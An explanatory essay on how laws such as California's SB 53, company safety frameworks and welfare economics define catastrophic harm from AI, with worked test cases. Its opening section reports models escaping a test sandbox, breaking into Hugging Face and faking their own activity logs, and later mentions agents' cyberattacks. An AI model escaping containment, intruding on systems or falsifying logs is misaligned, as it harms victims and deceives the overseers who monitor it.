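# How to define catastrophic harm from AI: deaths, welfare, human capabilities and other measures

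## What a definition of catastrophe has to decide

Catastrophic harm from artificial intelligence is harm so severe that lawmakers, AI companies or researchers set it apart from ordinary damage. No definition is generally accepted. Most laws and company policies set the threshold in deaths, injuries and dollars. Economists and philosophers have developed other measures of harm to people, some of which would set a quite different threshold.

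A developer's legal duties can depend on where the line falls. In September 2025 California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a law on "frontier" models, roughly the ones whose training takes the most computing power. It requires a large developer to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, comply with that plan, summarise its assessments of those risks when it releases a new model, and report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reports (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Because SB 53 binds a developer to its own plan, the wording a company chooses can also create legal duties. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, relied on this when it alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments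 it had committed to (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026).

A hack in July 2026 shows how the wording of a definition can affect what must be reported. OpenAI had switched off its models' safety filters to measure how well the models could hack. The models got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 AI agents (programs that pursue a goal through many steps without supervision) took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. At a hearing in August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

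KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons why the Act did not apply: it covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. The statute puts more weight on the harm. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require a death, a bodily injury, or actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Only this kind has an exception for evaluations, which covers tests designed to elicit such deception. Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks a good deal like deceiving a developer. But the clause also requires a "materially increased catastrophic risk", so whether it applies still depends on how the Act defines catastrophic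 risk.

A company can still face legal action over harm that falls below the line. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. In the same week, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would cut the reporting window to 48 hours and let officials order an emergency shutdown of a model. A shutdown would require compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The recommendations are not binding unless the legislature acts. If it does, whether a model keeps running could depend on how "catastrophic" is defined.

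### What the definition is for

A definition of catastrophe can trigger a duty, supply the severity term in a risk estimate, or help people rank risks against each other. These uses have different requirements, and I think a fair amount of disagreement about definitions comes from people having different uses in mind.

A legal trigger must be one that a company can apply in advance and an official can check afterwards. It must also be low enough that the duty begins while action can still help.

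Estimating the likelihood of severe harm requires first defining severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an external review of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, in which Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". To continue, the reviewers built their own definition from a New York law and a British government scale: more than a billion dollars of economic impact, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

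A definition used to rank risks needs a higher threshold than one used to trigger legal duties. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used five levels of severity and reserved the highest, "catastrophic", for harms such as more than 1 million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars of damage. California's SB 53 starts at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. If the survey's top level had started at 50 casualties, a bad train crash would have received the same score as a global pandemic. Under a California threshold of a million deaths, a developer could foresee an attack that kills half a million people and would not have to give the state an assessment of it.

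### Severity and probability

Severity is how bad an outcome would be, and probability is how likely it is. The everyday phrase "big risk" combines the two. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) follows the standard usage in risk management, where a description of a risk includes both its consequences and their likelihood. The word "catastrophic" normally describes only the consequences. In this sense, a one-in-a-billion chance of a million deaths is a catastrophic risk, though hardly anyone would call it a big one.

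SB 53 states severity in numbers but describes probability only as "foreseeable and material". Two honest developers could therefore agree on everything a model might do and on how many people would die, but still disagree about whether the Act applies.

A risk threshold is a combined level of severity and probability beyond which a risk is unacceptable or a duty begins. In the tidiest version, a company would state both as numbers and multiply them to get the expected harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded company policies on whether they do this and gave one of them 0%. That policy mentioned possible harms as large as millions of deaths but attached no probability to any of them. It relied instead on thresholds for what a model can do.

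The distinction also matters for interpreting incidents. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, so its severity measured in deaths was low, but it may still be evidence that worse incidents are more likely than people had assumed. A reporting duty that applies only after deaths or injuries will miss this kind of evidence.

### The five choices

Any definition of catastrophe has to settle what to count, how much of it is enough, the unit over which it is measured, the baseline it is compared with, and how much AI must have contributed to causing it. Drafters sometimes settle one of these points by leaving it out of the definition.

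A definition's harm metric is what it counts, such as deaths, dollars, years of welfare, or people below some minimum. The choice of metric has the largest consequences, because a harm that isn't counted cannot qualify as catastrophic at any scale. The survey of 272 experts used a scale with ten areas of harm, including physical, financial and social harm, but none covered harm suffered by AI systems. For the welfare of AI systems, the experts were instructed to adjust the column on human and civil rights.

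Published thresholds for how much harm counts as catastrophic vary widely. SB 53 sets the threshold at 50 people, and the survey sets it at a million. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* uses several million deaths, or severe disruption to the global social and political order. Grey and Segerie (2025), in the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, reserve the word for risks that affect about 10% of the world's population (some 800 million people), though "affect" includes harms much less severe than death. They also give the term an upper limit, because they define catastrophic risks as those humanity can recover from and existential risks as those it cannot. *Dimensional Characterization* instead treats existential risks as the most severe catastrophic risks.

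Legislators can change such a number quite easily. In the summer of 2025, a California State Assembly analysis described a version of SB 53 that set the threshold at more than 100 people. By the hearing on 11 September, the version the Assembly described set it at more than 50.

A definition that counts both human harm and money also has to choose a ratio between them. SB 53 pairs 50 casualties with 1 billion dollars of property damage, or 20 million dollars per casualty. The survey pairs a million deaths with 100 billion dollars, or 100,000 dollars per death. Probably nobody intended either figure as the price of a life, but the weight of money relative to lives differs between the two definitions by a factor of 200.

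A definition has to specify whether it covers only harm from one incident or also harm that accumulates over time. SB 53 counts only harm from a "single incident", and so does the British government scale that the DeepMind reviewers consulted. Grey and Segerie describe "systemic" risks, such as mass unemployment or the concentration of power, that emerge from many ordinary decisions and don't require any AI system to behave badly. A single-incident rule has trouble counting this kind of harm, however large the total.

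The baseline for measuring harm might be the world as it was before AI or the world as it would have been without AI. These differ whenever things were already changing. If a region was losing jobs for a decade before AI arrived, a definition using the first baseline counts all the later losses as harm from AI, while one using the second counts only some of them. SB 53 uses the second kind of baseline when it excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere. The baseline also determines whether benefits to some people can offset losses to others, which few definitions mention.

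A definition has to decide how much the AI must contribute to causing the harm. Suppose an attacker does most of the work on a weapon and a model supplies the missing step. SB 53 requires only that the model "materially contribute" to the harm. New York's bill, as it stood in autumn 2025, required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, which Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as a narrower standard (New York has since amended its text). SB 53 also restricts how the harm can come about. The model must have helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The same number of deaths by another route would not count as catastrophic under the Act, whereas Grey and Segerie keep the cause of a risk and its severity on separate axes.

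The Act directs California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year and recommend updates, but it does not require this for "catastrophic risk".

### Two meanings of "capability"

Writers on AI and writers on human development use "capability" to mean unrelated things. A model capability is something an AI system can do. SB 53 uses the word in this sense when it requires developers to explain how they identify models with "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". Grey and Segerie also use it this way when they list deception and autonomous replication among dangerous capabilities. Model capabilities are possible causes of harm, and engineers test for them before release.

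In the work of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, a human capability is a real opportunity for a person to do or be something of value, such as living in a decent home or taking part in politics. Capabilities in this sense are among the things people can lose, whereas the capabilities of AI systems are a possible source of harm. Rapid growth in capabilities is therefore alarming if the word refers to AI systems, but excellent news if it refers to people.

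### Five positions

The most common approach is to count deaths, injuries and property damage. This is appealing because an official can check the count without first deciding what makes a life go well.

Another approach measures lost welfare, where welfare is how well people's lives go for them. The unit is often the WELLBY, which is one point of life satisfaction on a 0-to-10 scale for one person for one year. This measures an early death and a long period of misery in the same unit.

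People who define harm in terms of human capabilities count how many people have lost real opportunities, for example to be healthy or housed. On this view, someone can suffer a grave loss without dying, and perhaps without feeling any worse.

People most concerned with the long term ask whether humanity as a whole has lost control over its institutions or its future. The extreme case is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an outcome about as bad because most of the value of humanity's future is lost.

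The last position is to score several kinds of harm side by side rather than choose one metric. The survey of 272 experts did this by including damage to democratic norms and privacy alongside deaths and financial losses.

### Four test cases

Four invented cases, none of them a forecast, help show where these positions differ. Each case includes only the harms in its description, although real disasters combine several kinds of harm. A real epidemic, for example, would also close businesses and frighten people who never fell ill.

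- Outbreak: an AI-assisted release of a pathogen kills 20,000 people in one event. Each of them loses 40 years of life.
- Outage: a cyberattack by an AI system causes 200 billion dollars of losses and no deaths. Within a year engineers have restored everything.
- Slump: over several years AI takes the paid work of 50 million people. Their life satisfaction falls by 1 point for 5 years, and 10 million of them can no longer secure housing or medical care. There is no single incident.
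- Sidelining: people stay as healthy, as well housed and as satisfied as before, but they permanently lose all influence over the economy and government.

Sidelining is the hardest of the four cases to picture, because losing influence would probably eventually affect people's health, homes or mood. In this case, by assumption, people lose only their influence.

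## Counting deaths, injuries and property damage

Three American states now define catastrophic risk from frontier models in nearly identical words, using thresholds for casualties and dollars of damage. OpenAI and Anthropic have published definitions of the same type with much higher thresholds.

### The state laws

California's came first. Under SB 53, in AGORA's copy of the enacted text, a risk has to pass a test of harm and a test of conduct. The test of harm is that a frontier model would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than 1 billion dollars in "damage to, or loss of, property", in a single incident. The test of conduct is that the model does at least one of these things in that incident:

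- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The test of conduct excludes some losses that exceed the numerical limits. Expert-level help counts only if it is for one of the listed weapons. Suppose a gang uses a model as a skilled assistant, directing it at every step, and steals 2 billion dollars from a bank. The loss is twice the limit, but the theft probably falls outside the definition because people supervised the model throughout. A state lawyer might argue that a model doing what its developer forbids has "evaded control", though the phrase more naturally describes a model acting against instructions. The theft would clearly qualify if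 the model had carried it out unsupervised.

The Act defines property as "tangible or intangible", which presumably covers data, trade secrets and cryptocurrency. In February 2025 hackers stole about 1.5 billion dollars in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea, and nobody was hurt. If a frontier model had done the same thing on its own, it would have caused a catastrophe under California's definition. None of the three state laws defines "serious injury", and it isn't obvious whether the term includes lasting psychiatric harm.

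SB 53 also excludes some risks that would otherwise qualify. It excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere, but only if the other source is not a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model, of which frontier models are the largest). Otherwise, any developer could argue that dangerous information was already public because a rival's chatbot provided it. The Act also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so a lawful military strike planned with a frontier model could kill thousands of people without being a catastrophe under the Act. It also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model itself did not materially contribute.

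An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Newsom vetoed that September, was vaguer about casualties. Its definition of "critical harm" referred to "mass casualties" without giving a number. For cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and certain crimes by a model, at least 500 million dollars of damage was enough on its own. The definition included cyberattacks for which a model gave precise instructions, so an attack by human hackers with a model's help could have qualified. A catch-all covered other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity. SB 53 replaced "mass casualties" with a number, doubled the damage threshold and dropped the catch-all.

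New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act sets its limit at more than 50 people, though some published accounts give 100, the figure in an earlier version. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or at least 1 billion dollars in damages, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after the legislature had agreed to amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), repeals the earlier article and substitutes California's definition, with "more than fifty people".

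The Illinois General Assembly copied the same definition, including the list of conduct and the exclusions, into SB 315, now the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it "virtually identical" to the other two. The Illinois law and the amended New York law both take effect on 1 January 2027.

The shared definition triggers different duties in each state. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they have good reason to believe one has happened. From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

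The newer laws in New York and Illinois make it somewhat easier to revisit the definition. California's mandatory annual review does not cover the term "catastrophic risk", but the agencies in the other two states must include any changes they recommend to their Acts in their yearly reports. A later bill in the New York State Senate would go further by having the state's AI office update its regulations as scientific understanding of catastrophic risk changes.

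### The company policies

OpenAI uses two definitions at once. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs, defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with SB 53 and European rules, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. The thresholds in the *Preparedness Framework*, the older document, are at least 40 times as high for casualties and 200 times as high for money.

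OpenAI explains in the newer framework that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently because it covers the company's own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. When OpenAI (2026) published the newer framework in May, it called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of that approach. The newer framework mentions only fatalities where SB 53 also counts serious injuries. The omission probably has no legal effect, since OpenAI presents the newer framework as its plan for catastrophic risks as California defines them, and the Act's wording would govern.

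OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets four criteria besides severity for the risks it tracks most closely. There must be a plausible route from the model to the harm, and tests must be able to measure the relevant model capability. The harm must also be new compared with what people could do using the tools of 2021, and either felt immediately or impossible to remedy by any feasible means. A slow, reversible harm would fail the last criterion even if it cost a trillion dollars. These criteria narrow the definition in roughly the way that California's list of conduct does.

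The first version of this policy, OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, already referred to hundreds of billions of dollars but described harm to people only as severe harm to, or the death of, "many individuals". It also stated that catastrophic risk included existential risk, which the 2025 definition doesn't mention. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The existing version still applied on 1 September, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that a model called Astra had reached the framework's highest level of cybersecurity risk.

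Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has much the same purpose. Its first version, from September 2023, described catastrophic risks as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It counted only devastation that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened otherwise. This appears to be a much stricter test of causation than California's "materially contribute". Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, so the 2023 wording may not describe its current commitments.

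Google DeepMind has declined to name a figure. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan, Turner and colleagues at the company treat the permanent destruction of humanity as a clear example of severe harm. For less extreme cases, they write that society, not Google DeepMind, should decide which harms are severe. That is a reasonable view of who should have the authority, but the company still needs a number because it has to judge which model capabilities are dangerous enough to need safeguards, and that judgment involves some idea of how bad the result could be. Without a stated figure, outsiders have trouble checking the judgment, as the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case found when they had to write their own definition.

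The last column of this table divides each text's money limit by its limit on people.

| Text | People | Money | Dollars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | "Mass casualties" | 500 million, for some kinds of harm | No figure possible |
| California SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than 1 billion, property | 20 million |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least 1 billion | 10 million |
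| New York RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than 1 billion, property | 20 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than 1 billion, property | 20 million |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions, economic damage | Roughly 100 million |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | More than 50 dead | 1 billion, property | 20 million |
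| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (2023 version) | Thousands dead | Hundreds of billions | Roughly 100 million |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | No figure | No figure | No figure possible |

### What the numbers imply about lives and money

The figure of 100 million dollars for OpenAI comes from reading "thousands" as 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" as 200 billion dollars, but other readings are just as fair. If "thousands" means nearly 10,000 people, the rate falls to about 20 million dollars, the same as California's. If "thousands" means 2,000 but "hundreds of billions" means nearly a trillion dollars, the rate rises to about 500 million.

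A higher rate means that a financial loss must be larger to count as much as a death. On the middle reading, OpenAI's policy therefore gives money a fifth of the weight that SB 53 does.

The US government has its own rate, which it uses to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Economists call this rate the value of a statistical life, and it measures what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. Suppose that each of 10,000 people would pay 1,370 dollars to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay 13.7 million dollars to prevent, on average, one death among them, so the value of a statistical life in this group is 13.7 million dollars. In practice, economists estimate it largely from how much more workers earn in jobs with a slightly higher risk of death.

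Each US government agency sets its own value of a statistical life. The Department of Transportation's is among the best known, at 13.7 million dollars for analyses in 2024 dollars. SB 53's rate of 20 million dollars per death is about one and a half times as high, the 10 million implied by New York's original bill is somewhat lower, and OpenAI's 100 million is about seven times as high. SB 53's rate is surprisingly close to the Department's, given how loosely the drafters seem to have chosen their numbers. At the Department's rate, 1 billion dollars corresponds to about 73 deaths.

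Injuries change the comparison a good deal, because SB 53 counts a seriously injured person the same as a dead one. The Department of Transportation grades injuries on a six-step scale and values the third step, "serious", at 10.5 per cent of a death, or about 1.4 million dollars. At that rate, 51 serious injuries come to roughly 73 million dollars. Those injuries meet California's definition, but property damage has to reach nearly 14 times that value to meet it. A court might well read "serious injury" as something graver than the Department's third step, which would narrow the difference.

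The official figure is also an imperfect standard for judging these laws. It measures what Americans will pay to avoid small, familiar risks such as car accidents. Because it rises with income, the same method gives a lower figure in a poorer country. It may be too low for a disaster that kills many people at once, which is why some regulators set stricter limits for such accidents.

A statute can apply to events that cause more than 50 casualties or more than 1 billion dollars in losses without implying that the two are equally bad. The legislature might include the money threshold simply because it wants to hear about very large thefts, and might choose 1 billion because it is a round number.

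The two limits apply separately, which supports this reading. If the drafters had considered 20 million dollars equivalent to one death, they would have had reason to let the two kinds of harm add up. As it is, an incident that kills 45 people and destroys 900 million dollars of property meets neither limit, although at 20 million dollars a death the combined harm would be 1.8 billion dollars.

The drafting history also suggests that legislators did not base these thresholds on how much money a life is worth. The July 2025 version of SB 53 that the California State Assembly analysed paired 100 people with 1 billion dollars, or 10 million dollars per person. The legislature later cut the number of people to 50 but kept the dollar amount, which doubled the implied rate to 20 million. New York's rate doubled in the same way. A bill for a different Illinois law, the Illinois General Assembly's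 *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, still has 100 people and 1 billion dollars. It is unlikely that legislators in two states decided within a year that a life was worth twice as much money as they had thought.

The rates are still useful because they show which kind of event will qualify first. They matter even more when someone uses a definition to rank risks, because comparing a deadly event with an expensive one requires an exchange rate between deaths and dollars, even if nobody chose it deliberately. Outage's 200 billion dollars of losses are as bad as 10,000 deaths at SB 53's rate, about 14,600 at the Department of Transportation's and 2,000 at OpenAI's. Outbreak, with 20,000 deaths, is worse at all three rates. But the survey of 272 experts implied a rate of 100,000 dollars per death, which makes Outage as bad as 2 million deaths, or a hundred Outbreaks.

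### The case for counting

Deaths are easier to verify than almost any other serious harm. Doctors and coroners already record them, and whether someone has died doesn't depend on a theory of what makes a life go well. The cause is also fairly easy to establish when the deaths result from a single violent event. If an engineered pathogen kills 20,000 people, laboratories can identify it in the victims, and investigators know that it would have killed nobody if it hadn't been released. By contrast, a fall in life satisfaction could have dozens of causes, and economists would argue for years about how much of it was due to AI.

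Even so, a count can be badly wrong when a disaster kills people indirectly. About two weeks after Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in September 2017, the official death toll was 34, and by the end of the year it was 64. In August 2018 the government raised it to 2,975, after researchers at George Washington University compared deaths after the storm with the number normally expected. A rule that applied above 50 deaths would not have applied in those first two weeks, when the emergency was at its worst. Counting therefore works best for the sudden, direct killings that SB 53 mainly describes, and less well for something like a long power grid failure, where people die because a dialysis machine stops or a road stays closed.

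A second argument for counting deaths, injuries and property damage is that people can accept this measure for different reasons. A utilitarian thinks a death is bad because of the good years the person loses, while someone who thinks in terms of rights may object to the killing itself. They can support the same law without settling who is right. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), argued that legal systems depend on this kind of agreement, in which people accept a particular result and leave the deeper reasons open. Legislators who defined catastrophe by lost welfare or lost opportunities would have to take a side in disputes that they can avoid by counting deaths. This is probably the best philosophical argument for the approach, and it doesn't require anyone to believe that death is the only thing that matters.

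Counting equal amounts as equal harm is harder to justify for money than for deaths. A billion dollars of damage might be one data centre, or the homes of 20,000 families at 50,000 dollars each. The law treats these losses as equal, but many people who count all deaths equally would disagree. Counting in dollars gives more protection to expensive property, and poor people own little of it.

Supporters of a narrow definition also value it as a limit on the state. Governor Hochul complained in her signing memorandum for the RAISE Act that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. She was criticizing the bill as a whole, but her complaint applies especially to the definition because so many duties depend on it. Under SB 1047's catch-all, a developer would have had to guess which harms an official might consider comparable to mass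 casualties, whereas SB 53 at least lists the harms it covers.

A law with a broader definition of "catastrophic" could be abused. If the definition included severe damage to democracy, a state attorney general, who is usually an elected party politician, would have to decide whether a chatbot's answers about an election were catastrophic. Some people who worry a great deal about AI and democracy would still rather not give an official that power.

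### The harm that it leaves out

Most of the harm people suffer, such as losing jobs, homes, relationships, privacy or influence, neither kills them nor damages their property. The obvious objection to counting deaths and property damage is that AI could cause millions of people such losses without adding to the count.

Defenders reply that a law on catastrophic risk is one law among many. Employment law and unemployment insurance deal with lost jobs, consumer and privacy law deal with fraud and surveillance, and injured people can sue. OpenAI similarly says that its other safety work addresses many harms below its policy's threshold, and that it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. On this view, a definition that covered every harm would be worse even for people who care about all of them, because a safety team with 40 catastrophes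 to prevent would do a poor job on the few that could kill thousands.

This reply is largely convincing for harms that are already illegal. California's attorney general did not need a catastrophe to sue OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks. But the other laws have some of the same gaps as SB 53. SB 53 may not count lost income, and American courts often refuse to award damages for it in negligence cases when the person suing suffered no injury or property damage. After a gas leak at Aliso Canyon near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes in 2015, local businesses sued the gas company over the customers they had lost. The California Supreme Court ruled against them in 2019 for this reason.

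The reply is even weaker for lost work. Replacing an employee with software is normally legal, so there is nobody to sue. Unemployment insurance lasts at most about 26 weeks in most states, and it was designed for people who would soon find another job. If tens of millions of people lost their work for years, existing law would help them only a little.

Unemployment insurance helps people after they lose their jobs, but it doesn't require companies to assess that harm beforehand. SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks in advance and forbids materially false statements about them, but these rules don't cover job losses. A company that privately expected its next model to eliminate millions of jobs would not have to disclose this under SB 53, and it could tell the public the opposite without violating the Act's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk.

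The defenders' reply therefore justifies a narrow statute better than it justifies a narrow concept of catastrophe. A legislature can have good reasons to regulate only deaths and property damage in a particular Act, but those reasons don't show that researchers comparing the dangers of AI should treat all other harms as minor. Calling only the regulated harms "catastrophic" makes researchers more likely to do so.

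### The four test cases

Outbreak qualifies as catastrophic under almost every definition. Its 20,000 deaths are about 400 times California's threshold and amount to "thousands". A model that gave expert-level help in creating or releasing the pathogen also meets the conduct test, though SB 53 excludes help that only repeated information the attackers could have found in a library. Anthropic's 2023 wording applies less clearly, because the person who releases a pathogen is arguably the direct cause of the deaths. But the policy treated help with biological weapons as a central example, so the company evidently meant to include such cases. None of these definitions counts the 40 years of life that each victim loses, so 20,000 deaths among people with a month to live would count the same.

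The Outage case is harder to classify. Its 200 billion dollars of losses just qualify as "hundreds of billions" of economic damage under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. SB 53 requires damage to property or loss of it, but much of the cost of a large outage is lost business income. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of computers. Parametrix, which insures against such failures, estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies 5.4 billion dollars. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, but hardly any property was destroyed.

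The July 2025 version of SB 53 covered "damage to rights in money or property", according to the California State Assembly, whose later analysis shows that the reference to money was gone by September. The earlier wording might have covered lost sales, though this isn't certain, since a shop has no right to its customers' money until they buy something. The final wording makes it harder to argue that lost sales count.

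A lawyer could still argue that a business that cannot use its computers has suffered a "loss of" property while they are down. Businesses made much the same argument to their insurers after the closures of 2020, and American courts mostly rejected it. But those insurance policies usually required a "physical" loss. SB 53 does not use that word, and it covers intangible property such as data. The limit is also low compared with the size of the case. Outage would meet it if just over half of one per cent of the 200 billion dollars were corrupted data and ruined equipment rather than lost income.

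The answer also depends on who controlled the AI system. Outage meets SB 53's conduct test if the system attacked without meaningful human oversight or had evaded the control of its developer or user. If hackers supervised the system closely, Outage is probably not a catastrophe under SB 53, even if the attack destroyed all $200 billion worth of property.

Slump does not qualify in California, New York or Illinois. The case as described involves no deaths or injuries, a job is not property in the ordinary sense, and no model engages in any of the listed conduct. Slump would also fail the rule that the harm must come from a single incident. Whether it meets OpenAI's definition is less clear, because that definition refers to economic damage. If each of the 50 million people lost only 10,000 dollars of pay a year, the total would be 500 billion dollars a year. But employers would save the wages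 that workers lost, and the overall economy might grow, so an economist could reasonably deny that there was any net damage. Under OpenAI's other criteria, the harm probably counts as neither immediate nor irremediable, because it builds up over several years and a government could relieve much of it with payments and housing.

Sidelining scores zero because nobody dies or is injured, and nothing is damaged or lost except influence. SB 53 lists a model "evading the control" of its developer or user as one of its three kinds of conduct, and OpenAI's newer framework has a category for loss of control, but both treat losing control of a model as a way people might be killed or robbed. The Act does not count it as a harm in itself, however many people lose control or for however long. OpenAI's 2023 policy might have covered Sidelining because it mentions existential risk, if permanently losing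 all influence over the economy and government is bad enough to qualify.

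## Measuring lost welfare

A rule that counts deaths and damaged property can't compare the 20,000 people who die in Outbreak with the 50 million who lose their jobs in Slump. Welfare provides a common unit, because an early death takes away years that would have been good to live, and long unemployment makes the remaining years worse. Slump causes the loss of about 50 times as many WELLBYs as Outbreak.

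The philosophical basis for this approach is welfarism, the view that only welfare has value in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* quotes a version by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that things are good or bad because of what they contribute to human life and its quality. If he is right, a power grid matters only because of what it does for people. A death matters because of what the person loses, and it would be odd to ignore an equal loss just because the victims are still alive. People who think that rights also matter can accept much of this argument, since almost everyone thinks welfare matters to some degree.

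### What makes a life go well

Philosophers disagree about what welfare is, and each of the three main theories supports a different way of measuring it.

Hedonists believe that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, a founder of utilitarianism, measured a pleasure by its intensity and duration. A hedonist would measure the harm from AI by asking people how they feel, much as Britain's statistics office asks people how happy and how anxious they felt yesterday. One objection is that, if duration counts, an oyster with only faint pleasure would, if it lived long enough, have more pleasure in total than a person has in 80 years of rich human life, yet many people would choose the human life. Critics also doubt that a pleasant illusion is as good for someone as the real thing.

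Desire theorists believe that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists moved towards this view because pleasure is inside people's heads and hard to compare, whereas choices are visible. Economists can use people's choices to rank their preferences, and can express the strength of those preferences in money. But people can want things that do them no good. Derek Parfit imagined a free, plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving for another dose every morning. Someone who took it would satisfy a strong desire every day and be no better off.

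Some desire theorists reply that only the desires of a fully informed person matter. John Rawls tested this idea by imagining a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. These theorists have to accept that a life spent counting grass is best for her.

On an objective list theory, some things are good for people even if they neither enjoy nor want them. Friendship, knowledge and autonomy are common candidates. A researcher who accepts such a list can check directly whether people have the things on it. Critics call the theory elitist, because it lets philosophers tell people what is good for them. On one compromise view, the listed goods benefit people only when they also bring pleasure or satisfy a desire.

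The choice of theory matters most for Sidelining. Nobody in that case feels worse, so a hedonist finds no loss of welfare. A desire theorist finds a loss if people wanted a say in how the economy and government work, and an objective list theorist finds one if self-government is on the list.

### DALYs, QALYs and WELLBYs

Health officials often measure harm in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. WHO, the World Health Organization, treats one DALY as the loss of a year of full health and calculates the total for a disease like this:

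DALYs = years of life lost to early death + years of healthy life lost to disability

To find the second term, statisticians multiply the number of people with a condition by a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death). A condition with a weight of 0.2 therefore adds 200 DALYs a year for every 1,000 people who have it. YHEC's *Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs)* (2016) traces the weights to "person trade-off" questions. In one version, if a respondent judges that an extra year of life for 2,000 blind people is as good as an extra year for 1,000 healthy people, blindness gets a weight of 0.5. In more recent surveys, members of the public say which of two described people is healthier.

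The quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, counts the years of health people have rather than the years they lose. A year in full health scores 1 and being dead scores 0. Patients answer a questionnaire about their mobility, pain, mood and so on, and analysts convert the answers into a score using other people's judgments, which often come from time trade-off questions. If someone thinks ten years with a condition are as good as seven in full health, each year with it scores 0.7. In a discussion of *Can we trust wellbeing surveys*, a pilot study, one researcher noted that QALYs, unlike DALYs, allow for states worse than death.

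Both units measure only health. Outbreak causes 800,000 DALYs, which is 20,000 deaths times 40 years of life lost per death. Slump causes none, because nobody in the scenario falls ill. In reality, some of the 10 million people without medical care would. Anyone measuring in DALYs would therefore rank Outbreak as far worse than Slump.

The WELLBY covers anything that changes people's answers on a 0-to-10 life satisfaction scale. In an example from the Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation, a woman gains 1 WELLBY if she goes from 3 to 4 for a year, or from 3 to 5 for half a year. The British version of the survey question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" The institute reports that people typically take less than 30 seconds to answer such questions and rarely refuse.

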